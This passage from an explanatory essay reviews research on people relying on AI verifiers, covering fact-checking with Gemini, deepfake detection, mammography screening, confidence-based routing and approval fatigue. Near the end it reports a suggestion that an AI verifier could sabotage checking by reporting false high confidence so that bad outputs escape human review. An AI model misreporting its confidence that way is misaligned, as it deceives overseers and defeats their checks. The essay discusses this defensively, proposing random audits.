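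### Deciding first

One common remedy is to have people reach their own verdict before they see the tool's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called *anchoring*. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study in which physicians made the best diagnoses when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis themselves.

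The evidence is mixed, though. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* compared advice given during the decision with advice given after a first judgement, and found no difference in how well people detected deepfakes. The freelancers also gave their own estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and were still about as accurate as the model.

Judging an output before seeing the tool's verdict probably helps when that judgement contains information the verdict would otherwise lead people to ignore. A physician's diagnosis usually does, but a layperson's guess about Lojban grammar is close to chance. Judging first also takes effort. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that designs which force people to think reduce over-reliance, but that users like them less than easier ones. A company that evaluates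 its software by user satisfaction might therefore remove a feature that reduces over-reliance.

### Warnings and compulsory checks

A general warning that a tool makes mistakes can change how often people follow it, but it doesn't help them identify which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and a warning leads an editor to reject one verdict in ten at random. She will reject nine correct verdicts for every wrong one. The warning may still be useful if it prompts her to look for the original clip, because she can catch mistakes through that search.

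The effects of warnings about the danger of fakes seem no easier to predict. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants who had read about deepfake kidnapping scams and cyberbullying followed 63% of "synthetic" verdicts from the supposedly worse detector and 57% from the better one. The other group showed the reverse pattern. Those who read the warning may have preferred a detector that errs on the side of caution. However, they did not report seeing deepfakes as riskier than the other group did, so it's unclear whether the warning worked as the researchers intended.

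Software can also require people to approve each step. Islam and colleagues built an AI system for reviewing research literature that would not continue until the user had approved its search strategy, its choice of papers and its final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 participants said they had high trust in its summaries without further checking. This survey result does not show that anyone skipped a check, but it suggests that people can be required to approve each step and still not want to check very much. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who must approve many actions in a row stop paying attention to what they are approving. They propose deliberate friction at important points, staff rotation and exercises to maintain skills. This proposal comes from a position paper, and the combination still needs testing.

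### Explanations

Explanations may make all advice more convincing without helping people distinguish good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the explanations did not help people recognise wrong advice. Appropriate reliance can still rise because, when most advice is right, following all of it slightly more often improves the overall score.

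*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the two-part measure and found a clearer trade-off. Compared with explanations that listed important features, explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to stand by their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Taken separately, these two results would lead to opposite recommendations about whether to use examples.

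Josephs and colleagues used a model that finds suspicious areas in a video and exaggerates them, so that the face in a deepfake ripples and warps. People caught 95% of the distorted fakes, compared with 73% of undistorted ones, and found the distortion more convincing than a line of text giving the model's verdict. When only one video in five was fake, they still caught 95% of the distorted fakes but only 55% of the undistorted ones.

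This communicates a correct verdict effectively, but the model creates the ripples itself, so seeing them does not independently confirm the verdict. If the model wrongly found artifacts in a genuine video, it would distort that face too, and viewers would presumably believe the distortion more readily than a written label. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model persuaded people much more than a one-line hint giving the same answer.

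Showing people the underlying evidence may work better than explaining it to them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI system, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. Still, it fits the experience with critiques, where a failing input or a genuine quotation lets readers test a claim instead of only reading a fluent statement of it.

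Specific advice can also help even if it is sometimes wrong. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025), a survey experiment with 489 people, advice about the specific email helped participants identify phishing better than generic tips did, although mistakes in the advice could reduce their accuracy. In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about fact-checkers or doctors.

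### Confidence and feedback

Unlike a general warning, a confidence score can show which verdicts to doubt. Suppose a detector is right about 80 of 100 clips. It gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and 40 with 57.5%, and its verdicts are right at those rates. The 40 less confident verdicts then contain 17 of the 20 mistakes, so an editor who can investigate only some of the clips knows which to check first.

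In practice the benefit is less certain. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing people an AI model's confidence helped them adjust their trust from case to case, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Knowing that a verdict is doubtful helps only if the person can find the answer another way. The scores must also be well calibrated on the material being checked. An editor who checked only the items with low confidence scores would miss any fakes that the detector had confidently passed, like those in the test by Rettinger and colleagues.

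These experiments support feedback most strongly, since participants in the study by Jones and colleagues learned to tell a good adviser from a bad one only when they found out the right answers. But people who delegate verification usually don't find out. A newsroom could provide some feedback by mixing clips of known origin into its editors' ordinary work and telling them afterwards how they and the detector had done. The editors would learn which verdicts to doubt on the kinds of fakes the newsroom included, though a good record on those could make them too trusting of verdicts on new kinds.

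## Whether a person with a verifier does better than either alone

An editor can learn from feedback which of her detector's verdicts to doubt and still be right less often than the detector. In that case the newsroom would make fewer mistakes without her. *Complementarity* is the opposite result, in which a person and a tool together do better than either does alone. If the person makes the final decision, the team's accuracy is

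team accuracy = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

Here *t* is the tool's accuracy, *a* is the person's accuracy on items the tool gets right, and *b* is the person's accuracy on items it gets wrong. Someone who accepts every verdict has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the tool. To beat the tool, the person has to correct more wrong verdicts than they spoil right ones:

(1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × (1 − *a*)

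Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 items and the person wrongly overrules 5% of its right verdicts. This introduces 4.5 errors, so the person has to correct more than 45% of the tool's ten mistakes for the team to do better than the tool alone. If the tool is right on 99 items, the same 5% rate introduces almost five errors and there is only one mistake to correct, so the team will do worse than the tool even if the person corrects it.

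With a 70% accurate tool, the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment could have reached 70% accuracy by copying it. The rates measured in the experiment imply that very experienced radiologists working with such a tool would be 71% accurate, barely better than the tool alone, and that inexperienced ones would be 62% accurate, which is worse than the tool alone.

### The average result

In most experiments, a person and an AI together have not outperformed the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Comparing only people with and without the tool would not have shown the second result.

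When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment, an AI that was 73% accurate helped people with two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes in every 100. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. That was below the AI's own 73%, so they must have changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

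This is discouraging for delegated verification, because people usually delegate when they expect the tool to be better. The losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as "real" or "fake".

A 2026 update for generative AI covers 420 papers and finds much the same (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*). Teams of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the update itself depends on delegated verification.

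Some teams of a person and a model do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the model alone or people alone, whichever did better. The order of work can matter too, but the evidence conflicts on which order is better. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which doctors with ChatGPT beat both doctors alone and ChatGPT alone, but only if ChatGPT gave the first diagnosis. In the study of physicians that Fu and Hanaki cite, the reverse order worked better.

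### Sending the doubtful cases to people

An organisation can give each case to either a person or the verifier, whichever is more likely to get it right, instead of having a person review every verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind by checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from real answers by the company's Gemini chatbot. They took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer for each sentence.

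The verifier was a version of Gemini that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The verifier's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. The verifier was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online and working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

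The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The benefit of sending such cases to people is

gain = share of cases sent × (people's accuracy − tool's accuracy on those cases)

The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total, so the gain was 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points, raising overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they decided only the cases where the AI did little better than guessing. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they scored, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

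### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with these 280 sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group different parts of the AI's output or none of it. The table gives individual accuracy for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

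| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right (*a*) | Right when the AI was wrong (*b*) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The evidence group's results fit the formula, since 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 is about 73.3. Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but made their judgments much worse when it was wrong.

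A likely reason is that the AI can quote sound evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The software checked that every quotation came word for word from a search result. If the AI found a relevant passage and misread it, a rater who saw only the passage could still read it correctly. A rater who also saw the AI's reasoning was given a complete argument for its verdict, which was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. Jain and colleagues did not check each step of the AI's work, so they could not confirm how often it drew a bad conclusion from good evidence.

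Raters also needed the AI to select the evidence. A list of search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts also made no clear difference, perhaps because they ignored the long text. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other material, evidence alone would be better than evidence with verdicts whenever the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting every verdict would be better than either. In practice, people would also do better on easier sentences, but the calculation shows why help that works on doubtful cases may be a poor choice for the rest.

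The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and took majority votes. These were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join this round, and the researchers compared its results with unassisted votes from the first experiment. The comparison between separate groups, 73.3% against 67.3%, is better evidence that the quotations helped.

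In a later round, unassisted raters reached 82.7% on the full set and 74.1% on the doubtful sentences. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%. Sending those sentences to unassisted people still worked, and overall accuracy was 90.3%. Practice may have removed the benefit of the evidence, which would fit the argument of *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), but weaker raters may also have dropped out by then.

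### When confidence does not find the right cases

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a broader study also directed by Rishub Jain, found much less benefit. It used questions about science, long stories, facts and possible deception by AI assistants. On 952 test items, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of lay participants was right 49.9% of the time. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

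People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect choice of which items to send to people would have added only about nine points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were. On the 122 test items chosen because the AI was least sure, individual participants scored 28.4% and the AI scored 37.7%. Questions the AI was unsure about were often hard for people too, so sending them to a person did not help.

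Participants who saw the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, scored 38.3% on these items. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the second increase could be due to chance. Weighting the two by how often the AI was right gives the overall gain:

0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 ≈ 9.9 points

About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from items the AI had right. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but participants did no worse on the items the AI got wrong than they had without help. Unlike the verdicts in the Gemini experiment, the suggestions did little to help people catch mistakes and caused few new ones.

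The results on deception are more worrying because the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In one set of conversations, people were better at spotting social manipulation and the AI was better at spotting technical threats, and people got one more of the 60 items right than the AI. Combining their judgments could have improved accuracy, but the AI's confidence could not be used to decide which cases to give to people and which to the AI.

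Splitting the work into smaller questions helped with some factual questions but did not solve this problem. In the deception tasks, the AI asked smaller questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked people whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

A doubtful case can also go to a stronger AI instead of a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a fast AI judge decided the cases it was confident about and passed the others to a judge that reasons at length. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything, at 41% of the fee. The method was weaker on pairs whose style was designed to mislead the judge. To justify human review on accuracy alone, a company therefore has to compare it with a stronger AI as well as with the original tool.

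### Breast cancer screening

Hospitals have tested a different way of dividing the work, in which an AI score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

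Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Fewer cancers were found between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), though the difference could be due to chance. AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

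Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here because only about eight women in 1,000 had cancer. A hospital should apply the team-accuracy formula separately to women with and without cancer.

The trial is good evidence that radiologists did better with AI, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show that the team did better than the AI would have. A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared a Google system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the reader 43.7%, counting cancers found over a longer follow-up. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women and the reader 95.2%, so the AI raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Radiologists might therefore add most by dismissing false alarms, provided they do not also dismiss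 too many cancers.

The British researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold when they ran it at 12 screening sites, because the new images differed so much from the earlier ones. Someone has to watch for such changes even if the AI reads every image.

Another design keeps the human and AI judgements separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first judgements. A high AI score sent the case to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This worked better than conventional reading. However, the design saves less work, since two people still read every mammogram.

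### Why keep a person when the tool is better

Jain and colleagues argue that even if a tool eventually beats every available reviewer on nearly every kind of case, people would still be needed to judge human values, because people are right by definition about what they want. That is persuasive when the question is about their own preferences. It doesn't apply to whether a sentence is true, and a reviewer can easily be wrong about what other people want. The argument supports letting people set the criteria, and revise them as their values change, more than it supports having someone check each output.

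Accountability is a better reason to involve people in individual decisions. If a detector wrongly labels a photographer's work as fake, she needs someone who can hear her objection, look at her original files and reverse the decision. European law also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to override them. But an organisation can be accountable without reviewing every verdict, by having managers answer for choosing the tool and staff investigate complaints. It would be unfair to blame a reviewer for an error that nobody in their position could have caught.

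A person who is less accurate than a tool can still improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. Suppose a tool is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a person on 80, with independent errors. They would disagree on 23 questions, including four of the tool's five mistakes. If the person overruled the tool each time, accuracy would fall to 80%. But if an expert used the disagreements to decide which questions to check, and settled all 23 correctly, accuracy would rise to 99%.

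There is some evidence from medicine that a person with a verifier does better than either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations with more than 2,100 written cases, in which groups that combined clinicians and AI models did best. A second AI would be cheaper than a clinician, but language models often make the same mistakes, so it may not catch the first one's errors.

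Jain and colleagues also suggest that an AI verifier could sabotage the checking. It could report high confidence in bad outputs so that they pass, and routing by confidence would then send none of them to people. Reviewers would have to see a random sample, or every case above a certain level of risk, whatever the verifier reported. The possibility of sabotage seems the best reason to keep human checks on a tool with an excellent record. Those checks work only if the reviewers can recognise sabotage, and the results on deception suggest that they sometimes can.

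### A check in name only

All these arguments assume that the person actually checks the output. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't change accuracy, but every output now comes with a human approval. This can make the system less safe, because managers who believe that reviewers are catching the tool's mistakes may cancel an audit that would catch some, just as the editors dropped their search for originals when they got a better detector.

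Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is likely to get worse with use. They draw on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train AI systems on approvals from people who have stopped paying attention.

This is a strong objection to routine approval, but not to every use of people. An organisation can estimate *b* by planting wrong verdicts. If reviewers catch almost none of them, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and either change the task or admit that the tool is deciding alone. Changing the task may also protect people's skills, because someone who just approves all 1,918 verdicts gets very little practice at judging whether a sentence is true. The raters in the Gemini experiments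 had to judge the sentences themselves, and they got better with practice.
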